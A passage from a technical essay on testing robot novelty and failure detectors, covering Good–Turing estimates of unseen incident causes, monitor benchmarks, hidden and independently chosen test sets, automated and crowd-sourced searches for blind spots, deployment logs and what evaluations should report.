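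### Estimating the untested share from incident records

A company with robots already at work can estimate $u$ from its incident records. Suppose the log contains 40 incidents in which a robot met a novel condition, and the engineers sort them by cause. Eight causes account for 28 of the incidents, and the other 12 incidents each have a cause that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident has a cause not yet in the log is the number of causes seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of incidents, $n$:

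$$\hat{u} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{40} = 0.30$$

To see why this works, take each of the 40 incidents in turn and imagine that it came last. It would have introduced a new cause only if no other incident shared its cause, which is true of 12 of the 40. If the incidents are independent and the probabilities of the causes don't change, any of the 40 could equally well have come last. If cause $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of the estimate is

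$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the probability that an incident has cause $i$ and the other $n-1$ do not. The sum is therefore exactly the expected unseen share after 39 incidents, which is slightly higher than after 40.

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes, and ecologists use it to estimate how many of the animals in an area belong to species they haven't yet recorded. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds random inputs to another to find bugs. Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the expected number of further inputs until something new appears. For the robot log, that is 1/0.30, or about three more incidents.

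The team can use 0.30 as $u$ only if it tests the detector on all 20 causes in the log, including the 12 that occurred once. If the team leaves out a cause that produced four of the 40 incidents, $u$ rises by about 0.1. Testing families that never appeared in the log could lower $u$, but the team can't estimate the reduction from the log.

Forty incidents also give only a rough estimate. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case expected squared error is between about 0.61/$n$ and 0.62/$n$, which for 40 incidents gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.12. If $u$ could reasonably be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.42, the lowest coverage for a detector with $d = 0.95$ could be from 0.78 down to 0.55. Halving the error would take 160 incidents.

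Small values of $u$ are especially hard to estimate. If every cause in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, yet a cause behind 2% of incidents has a 45% chance of not appearing among 40. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share can have a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when $u$ is 30%, but matters a great deal when the unseen 1% includes accidents that injure people.

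The estimate's assumptions cause more trouble than its random error. *STADS* says that the estimate covers only what the sampling can reach, and compares this to a net that may not catch species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, if incidents enter a log only when the detector raises an alarm, conditions in the detector's blind spots never appear, and $u$ looks smaller than it is. The log therefore needs another source, such as people who review a random sample of runs.

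The probabilities also have to stay fixed, and for robots they rarely do. The mix of incidents changes with a move from a warehouse to a hospital, winter weather, worn parts, and good maintenance. Suppose the engineers permanently fix a fault that caused 10 of the 40 incidents. Of the remaining 30, 12 still have a cause that occurred once, so the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Unforeseen incidents now make up a larger share of the total, even though they are no more frequent than before.

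Collecting more incidents may improve coverage only slowly if novel events have many rare causes. If 1,000 equally likely rare causes together account for 30% of novel events, then after 1,000 incidents, the causes not yet seen are still expected to account for 22% of novel events. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 6,000 incidents in total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this point about ISO 21448, under which engineers search for unknown hazards and fix them one after another. With a long tail of rare triggering events, finding enough of them may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks reassuring.

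Good–Turing estimates, like the bounds for families, depend on how the data are divided into types. Pal and colleagues show how quickly the number of examples per type falls as the divisions get finer. They sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from two people wearing motion sensors into 14 states by activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the wearable data fell into states with fewer than five examples.

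They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the match as a sign that the method applies generally. This is weak support, because dividing any dataset finely enough will push the figure towards 100%. Despite the Good–Turing framing, they calculated these results from raw frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes states with one to four examples, not unseen ones.

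A team can just as easily reduce $u$ to zero by defining types broadly. If the engineers merged their 12 one-off causes into four types of three incidents each, no type would have occurred only once, so the estimate of $u$ would be zero. But one type might be "camera faults", covering fog, a frozen image and a loose mount, and a detector that catches fog won't necessarily catch a frozen image. Merging the causes therefore moves the uncertainty from $u$ to $d$. The most useful types are those within which the detection rate is roughly constant, and finding them requires tests within each type as well as between types.

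### Catching novelty without catching failures

A detector that flags every novel condition can still miss many of the robot's failures, because policies also fail in ordinary conditions. In the LIBERO-Plus tests of the flow-policy detector, the policy failed in 21% of undisturbed runs and in an average of 52% of disturbed ones. If one run in ten were disturbed, a perfect novelty detector would catch only about 22% of all failures, and almost half of its alarms would interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

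The early systematic tests used image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) ran three monitors on 79 datasets. Each dataset mixed familiar images with novel ones of a single kind: new classes, noise, severe corruption, changed conditions such as snow, or small alterations designed to fool the classifier. For each alarm, the researchers checked whether the image was novel and whether the alarm prevented a wrong classification. Their main measure runs from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong, through 0 for random guessing, to 1 for one that is always right.

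On new classes, the monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23 at recognising novelty. Adding a monitor that could cancel the classifier's decisions also lowered the score on familiar German traffic signs from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones. That conclusion applies to the thresholds they used, some of which were poor. One monitor detected every unfamiliar Belgian sign but also flagged 99% of the familiar German ones. The classifier was also a small, old-fashioned network, so the exact numbers are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

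Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect novelty detector so that detector quality would not affect their results. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine novel sets, making 27 datasets, and tested two networks on each. Because they knew which images were novel, they had the detector reject all of those and accept the rest, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

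With new classes, which the network always misclassifies, the perfect novelty detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed the rest because the network also misclassified some familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, and on images designed to fool the network.

In one of their brightness examples, the network was 93.7% accurate on the original images and still 80.4% accurate at twice the brightness. If a test set had equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector, which flags every brightened image and no originals, would catch only about 76% of the network's errors. About 80% of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly.

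Guérin and colleagues also found that removing misclassified images from a monitor's training data raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with no change in precision. The gain is small, but it supports building robot failure detectors from successful runs only.

Römer and colleagues found similar results in later robot tests. They divided their runs into four groups, by whether the robot succeeded and whether the conditions were novel. A useful failure detector should give higher scores to failures in familiar conditions than to successes in novel ones. Both scores used by their detector, FIPER, did so on average. A simpler novelty detector, which measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations, raised an alarm on 76% of successful runs. On the chair task its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing.

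This objection has become common in work on robot failure. *SAFE* argues that robots with general-purpose policies will often receive unseen tasks, and that treating each one as a failure is too restrictive. *PREFAIL* (2026) observes that novelty-based detectors tend to declare failure too early in a run and with too much confidence. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps a novelty score but adds a second score that compares successive plans, and reports that the two catch different kinds of failure.

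Novelty detection can still be useful. A robot may succeed in nine runs in an unfamiliar room and break something in the tenth, and its operator may want to know about all ten. But the detection rate for novel runs measures something different from the detection rate for failed runs. Evaluators can report both by labelling each run for novelty and for failure, as Römer and colleagues did.

### Ranking detectors and finding blind spots

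A defender of held-out tests could accept this and still argue that the tests are meant to help developers compare detectors and find out what each one misses, not to measure coverage.

A high detection rate carries over to new conditions only if the tested perturbation families represent those conditions. The tests are still valuable for finding blind spots, because a miss is informative even if the families aren't representative. Once a test has exposed a blind spot, such as PEDM's for correlated noise, developers can decide whether it matters for their robot.

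Ranking is harder to defend in general. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) tests a deliberately crude rule on ADBench, a large collection of anomaly detection datasets. The rule counts how many of a case's features fall below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. It ranked second of five methods, ahead of three established or recent ones, though its differences from the others weren't statistically significant. Yet it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, where no single feature is extreme, and it would also miss the delayed joint sensor.

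The rule may have done well because many real anomalies are extreme values, which would make it a sensible choice. Röchner and colleagues are concerned that the average hides this dependence on the type of anomaly. On ADBench, methods differ much more when their results are separated by anomaly type. A method called LOF ranks low overall but beats the others on local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours.

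They propose grouping applications into scenarios that share features such as the type of anomaly, the kind of data and the time available for an alarm. A ranking from one dataset would then be evidence about others in the same scenario, though they admit it would not be a guarantee. They also discuss the objection that many narrow benchmarks would fragment the field and let every team find one where its method wins. They answer that the scenario, not the algorithm, should determine the measures.

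For a robot, this suggests that a ranking is more likely to carry over when the new conditions affect the same signals in a similar way, and that a shared label isn't enough. For example, "bad weather" would have been a poor scenario for one monitor that Ferreira and colleagues tested. On traffic signs, it scored 0.81 in heavy simulated snow but −0.28 in heavy fog. On a set of everyday objects and animals, it scored 0.47 in fog and −0.01 in snow.

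A detector's performance also depends on the task. In the FIPER experiments, the detector based on clusters of observations had the lowest average balanced accuracy of all the detectors but the highest on block stacking, so a developer who tested only on stacking would have picked it.

A ranking is also more trustworthy when one detector wins on nearly every family by a clear margin. If two equally good detectors have an even and independent chance of winning on each family, a given detector will win on all nine families in 1 of 512 tests on average, and on at least six in about a quarter of tests.

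Of the 13 detectors that *SAFE* tests with every policy, the same three ranked highest on familiar and withheld tasks, but the order of the others changed. One detector compares the policy's internal features with those from familiar tasks, and another compares sampled actions. The first scored nine percentage points higher than the second on familiar tasks but three points lower on withheld ones. A developer choosing between them would have needed the withheld tasks to rank them correctly.

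Finally, a team has to rank monitors on the task it needs them for. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across their 54 combinations of dataset and network, once for detecting novelty and once for detecting errors. The monitor that clearly caught the largest share of errors did not stand out as clearly at detecting novel images, so a team that chose by novelty detection could have passed it over.

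## Tests that the detector's developers do not choose

Developers who choose their own test families know roughly what their detector can do, and this can influence their choice, even unintentionally. They can avoid this by having an outside team, a search program or paid members of the public choose the tests, or by using a hidden test set or the events of real deployment. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on systems other than robot novelty detectors, so some of the evidence comes from board games, street photographs and web pages. Each method can prevent developers from designing the detector around a test condition. But the developers and the test still share something, such as a simulator or a list of categories, and this limits the conditions the test can contain.

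### An independent team

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called SAIL-ON to study how AI systems cope with novelty. One group of teams builds programs that generate novelties, and another builds the agents that must detect and handle them (*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, 2023). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the procedure for agents that play Monopoly.

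The evaluators use three categories of novelty. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar, such as the colour of a street. A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a type of building besides houses and hotels. A representation novelty changes the layout, for example by scrambling the board. The evaluators have about 45 to 50 novelties and keep secret the program that generates them.

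Each agent plays a series of games. The first few follow the usual rules, and every later game contains the novelty. The agent's builders don't know what will change or in which game. The agent must send a signal once it is confident that something has changed, and the evaluators also compare the share of games it wins before and after the change.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results, measured by an evaluator that DARPA funded separately. The table gives the agent's detection percentages, with the best competing agent's in brackets.

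| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Class | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Representation | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

The agent averaged 85% on attribute novelties, 45% on class novelties and 39% on representation novelties. If its builders had designed the test, they might well have concentrated on attributes, which are easy to vary in Monopoly, and reported an average close to 85%.

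Detection also did not reliably predict performance. The agent detected twice as many hard class novelties as its best competitor but won 29% of those games, against the competitor's 43%. With representation novelties it won 75% to 82% of its games, about the same as without any novelty, so missing them had little effect on its results. The published table has no detection figure for games without a novelty, so it doesn't show how often the agent raised a false alarm.

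The two sides still shared a lot of material. The builders could practise on the public simulator, its rule-based opponents and a public generator of example novelties, and the evaluators occasionally released some of the secret novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas admit that the test also depends on good faith, because an agent could detect a novelty from software cues, such as an unfamiliar name in the game's log, instead of from the change in play.

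A SAIL-ON working group also drew up a hierarchy of eight kinds of novelty, including changes to objects, actions, rules and goals. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, uses the same hierarchy. The hierarchy helps evaluators test a wide range of novelties, but both evaluators and developers are likely to overlook any kind it omits.

### A hidden test set that changes

A secret test becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. To prevent this, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, hid most of their test and planned to renew part of it every three months. The benchmark is for software that labels each pixel of a street photograph as road, car, person and so on. A detector has to pick out the pixels of objects outside these classes.

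One part of the benchmark consists of street photographs with objects such as cows and sofas pasted in. Developers get 30 of these images with labels, and the organisers keep 1,000 for the test. Another part consists of photographs of real obstacles, of which developers get 100 with labels and the organisers keep 275. For the third part, a script collects recently uploaded pictures of objects from the internet and pastes them into street scenes. The organisers withhold this part completely (*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Developers submit a program instead of its results, so the organisers can later run it on new objects.

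The table compares the March and June 2019 versions of the third part. The score is average precision, which averages precision over all detection rates. A random detector's score is about equal to the share of anomalous pixels.

| Detector | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Learned density of the network's internal features | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Distance to the nearest normal features | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Disagreement between random variants of the network | 52.1 | 54.7 |
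| Extra class for unfamiliar pixels | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Random | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The density detector, which Blum and colleagues developed themselves, fell from first place to fifth when the test changed. Its false alarm rate at 95% detection rose from 9% to 47%.

However, the organisers also changed how they pasted objects into the scenes, adding motion blur and glow effects. They attribute the fall to this change, so the new objects may not be the cause. Testing both pasting methods on both sets of objects would have separated the two effects. Either way, the density detector was sensitive to something that has little to do with whether an object belongs on a road.

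A hidden test can still lack variety. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) notes that the objects in the public images of real obstacles differ little in size and position. They take up 0.23% of the pixels, compared with 13.8% in one of the paper's own datasets.

The public images also give developers some guidance about the hidden ones. For example, *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) describes using the public images to choose between saved versions of a detector, then submitting the chosen version to the hidden test. The organisers intended the public images to be used this way, but it means that pasted objects and road obstacles are both familiar families by the time of the test.

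Scores on a hidden test can leak information too. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a detector, and chance shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest score will be nearly four points too high. Testing that version on the next set of objects would remove the advantage.

### Automated search

Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, wanted to do this for robot policies without setting up each difficult condition around a real robot. People first choose the factors to vary, such as the lighting. An image generator then edits ordinary camera images to match, and a vision-language model picks the best of four edits or rejects them all. Finally, an anomaly detector compares the policy's internal representation of each edited image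 with its representations of normal images. If the detector flags a share $\alpha_f$ of the images edited for factor $f$, the predicted success rate is

$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

The threshold is set so that this prediction is right in normal conditions. The two policies tested succeeded in about 65% of normal runs, so the detector has to flag about 35% of normal images. It is therefore reasonable for forecasting, but it flags too many normal images to be useful as an alarm.

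Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 trials on a real arm under twelve conditions. The average error in the predicted success rate was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

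Using this method to test a novelty detector would be somewhat circular, because the program that evaluates the conditions is itself a novelty detector. If both miss the same kind of change, the program will predict that the policy copes well, and nobody will look further. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find problems that don't show in the images, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

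They also used the forecasts to improve a policy. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts, and further training raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven and under other lighting and background colours by a factor of two to five. The three conditions can no longer serve as held-out tests of that policy because it has been trained on them. The improvement under other colours also suggests that the different colours were closely related conditions for the policy, so they should not count as separate families.

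In a simulator, a program can choose the test conditions as well as judge them. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches over 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some colours. The program runs the policy four times in each setting, then moves the search towards settings that cause more failures or produce internal states it has seldom recorded. Favouring rarely recorded states stops the search from repeatedly returning to the same weakness. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 98% of runs in the default settings but only 38% in a sample of the difficult settings that the search found.

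Zhao and colleagues give no credit for a setting in which all four runs fail, because they want successful runs for further training. A test of a detector would need a different rule, because a setting that makes the policy fail 80% of the time has a 41% chance of producing four failures and so getting no credit.

Their search also looks for failures of the policy, which an alarm might catch perfectly well. To find a detector's blind spots, a program could instead score each setting $\theta$ by the share of its $k$ runs that fail without an alarm:

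$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } j \text{ fails and no alarm sounds}]$$

The team would then need to repeat the worst settings with fresh runs. Suppose a detector has a 20% chance of missing each failed run, whatever the setting. If a search tries 800 settings with four runs each, and the policy always fails, the detector will miss all four runs in about one setting by chance. Even confirmed blind spots wouldn't give an estimate of coverage, because the program searches for bad conditions.

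A search can find only the perturbations its generator can produce. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies eight properties of a pick-and-place task, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. It can make an object heavier, up to 2 kg, but can't change the lighting. The searches of Majumdar and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues can change the lighting but can't make an object heavier. None of the three can freeze the camera or delay a sensor, however long it runs. The people who write the generator therefore still choose the perturbation families, and the program chooses only the settings within them.

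### Paying people to find mistakes

People can try things that nobody put into a generator. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid members of the public to find web pages that automatic classifiers would get wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content.

Random checks are a slow way to find serious errors of this kind. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, someone has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

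The researchers needed several attempts to get the payment rules right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system started showing the classifier's verdict immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and disputing correct verdicts. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hate speech that the classifier had labeled harmless. They also based the payment, up to 50 cents per page, on how confident the classifier had been in its mistake.

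With the final rules, 27% of the pages that workers submitted exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier, and more than 25% exposed one in the adult-content classifier. The usual check, a random sample with extra pages on which the classifier was unsure, found errors in 9% of pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that a bad page was harmless. These percentages don't show how often the classifiers fail in normal use, because the workers were looking for failures.

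The errors also formed patterns. A model trained on the workers' discoveries could distinguish the two kinds of error in their other discoveries, but did poorly on the errors from the random sample. The two methods therefore exposed different weaknesses, and a team would benefit from using both. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines human and automatic search, giving workers simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions.

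A robot version of the web-page tests could pay people for runs in which the robot fails while its novelty score stays low. Each attempt would take several minutes and require someone to reset the scene, and safety rules would forbid some of the most informative attempts. People would probably try changes they can make by hand in an afternoon, such as covering a camera, and rarely slower ones, such as wearing out a gearbox. The developers would still write the payment rules, and in the web-page tests those rules strongly affected the kinds of error that workers submitted.

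Organisers can also limit where people may search. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes a public challenge from Google to find images that might fool a classifier. Participants had to pick the images from an existing collection, using 24 labels, so they couldn't submit situations missing from that collection.

### Records from deployment

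The hardest requirement for an unknown condition is that nobody planned it, and only conditions that arise in real use meet it. To test a detector on such conditions, a team can freeze the detector and its threshold, then run it for several months, logging its alarms but showing them to nobody. Reviewers who haven't seen the scores then go through the robot's recordings and mark the incidents, and the team compares these with the alarms.

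The detector runs silently in this kind of test because an operator who saw an alarm might stop the robot, and then nobody would learn whether the run would have failed. Hiding the alarms also means that preventable accidents can happen, so the test is only reasonable if other safeguards protect people.

Field records omit events that nobody noticed, which is their main weakness. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech that a classifier labels harmless, which usually goes undiscovered. Robots have both kinds of failure. Everyone notices a smashed plate, but a part that the robot has slightly cracked may leave the factory unnoticed.

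This bias usually flatters the detector, because conspicuous events are more likely both to set off an alarm and to get into the log. Let $d$ be the true detection rate, $r_1$ the chance that a detected incident enters the log, and $r_0$ the chance that a missed one does. The detection rate calculated from the log is then

$$d_{\text{log}} = \frac{d\,r_1}{d\,r_1 + (1-d)\,r_0}$$

With $d = 0.5$, $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.3$, the log gives 0.75. Collecting more incidents in the same way won't correct this.

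Reviewers can estimate how many incidents a detector misses by checking a random sample of the runs without an alarm, but the estimate is imprecise if the sample contains few incidents. Suppose a robot completes 10,000 runs, and the detector raises an alarm in 200 of them. Reviewers check all 200 and find 60 incidents. They also check a random 5% of the other 9,800 runs and find two incidents, which suggests about 40 among all 9,800. The estimated detection rate is therefore 60 out of 100. Because the sample contains only two incidents, the 95% interval for the number missed is about 5 to 144, which corresponds to a detection rate between 29% and 93%.

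Reviewers can find only what the recordings show, so they could miss a frozen camera too. Gradual changes are hard to see in short clips. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several timescales to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. It adds that a detected shift can be a reason to retrain the detector. Once a team uses incidents for retraining, they become development data, and the team needs later records for its next test.

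The developers' influence doesn't disappear in deployment either. Their company chooses the sites and the sensors, and often decides what counts as an incident.

### What to report

A detection rate is much easier to interpret if readers know where the test conditions came from. An evaluation should report:

- who chose each family and its severities;
- the stage at which the developers first saw the family;
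- the detection rate for each family and severity, with the number of runs and the false alarm rate on normal runs;
- the family with the worst result;
- any condition that the testers dropped, the reason, and whether they had seen any detector results by then.

The table shows how this might look, with invented results.

| Family | Chosen by | Developers first saw it | Alarms, mild | Alarms, severe |
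|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Developers | While choosing the score | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lighting | Developers | While setting the threshold | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Loose camera | Outside team | After the final test | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sensor delay | Outside team | After the final test | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Worn gripper | Outside team | Dropped before testing because it broke the test objects | – | – |

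The detection rate is 94% on the developers' own families and 51% on the outside team's, for an overall rate of 72.5%. Sensor delay has the lowest rate of any family, at 30%. Readers could not see these differences in a paper that reported only the overall rate.

Dropping test conditions can unintentionally raise a detector's average score. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* extends the lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues to six simulated environments, giving 54 environment-fault pairs. The researchers fixed the fault severities before they saw any detector's results. They dropped 15 pairs and list the reason for each, such as an unstable simulation or a fault whose effect shrank at higher settings. They also disclose that they relaxed their rule on the minimum number of faults per environment before testing any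 detector.

The reporting is unusually careful, but the main average, an AUROC of 0.958 for the top detector, covers only the four faults that qualified in every environment: sensor noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift and a stuck command. In the original lander benchmark, the best detector's score for each fault averaged 0.98 across those four and 0.83 across the other five. The two hardest faults in that benchmark, delayed readings and changed movements tied to one action, each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. Faults that were hard to detect on the lander were often hard to control in a simulator, so the qualification rule removed difficult cases even though it ignored detector results.
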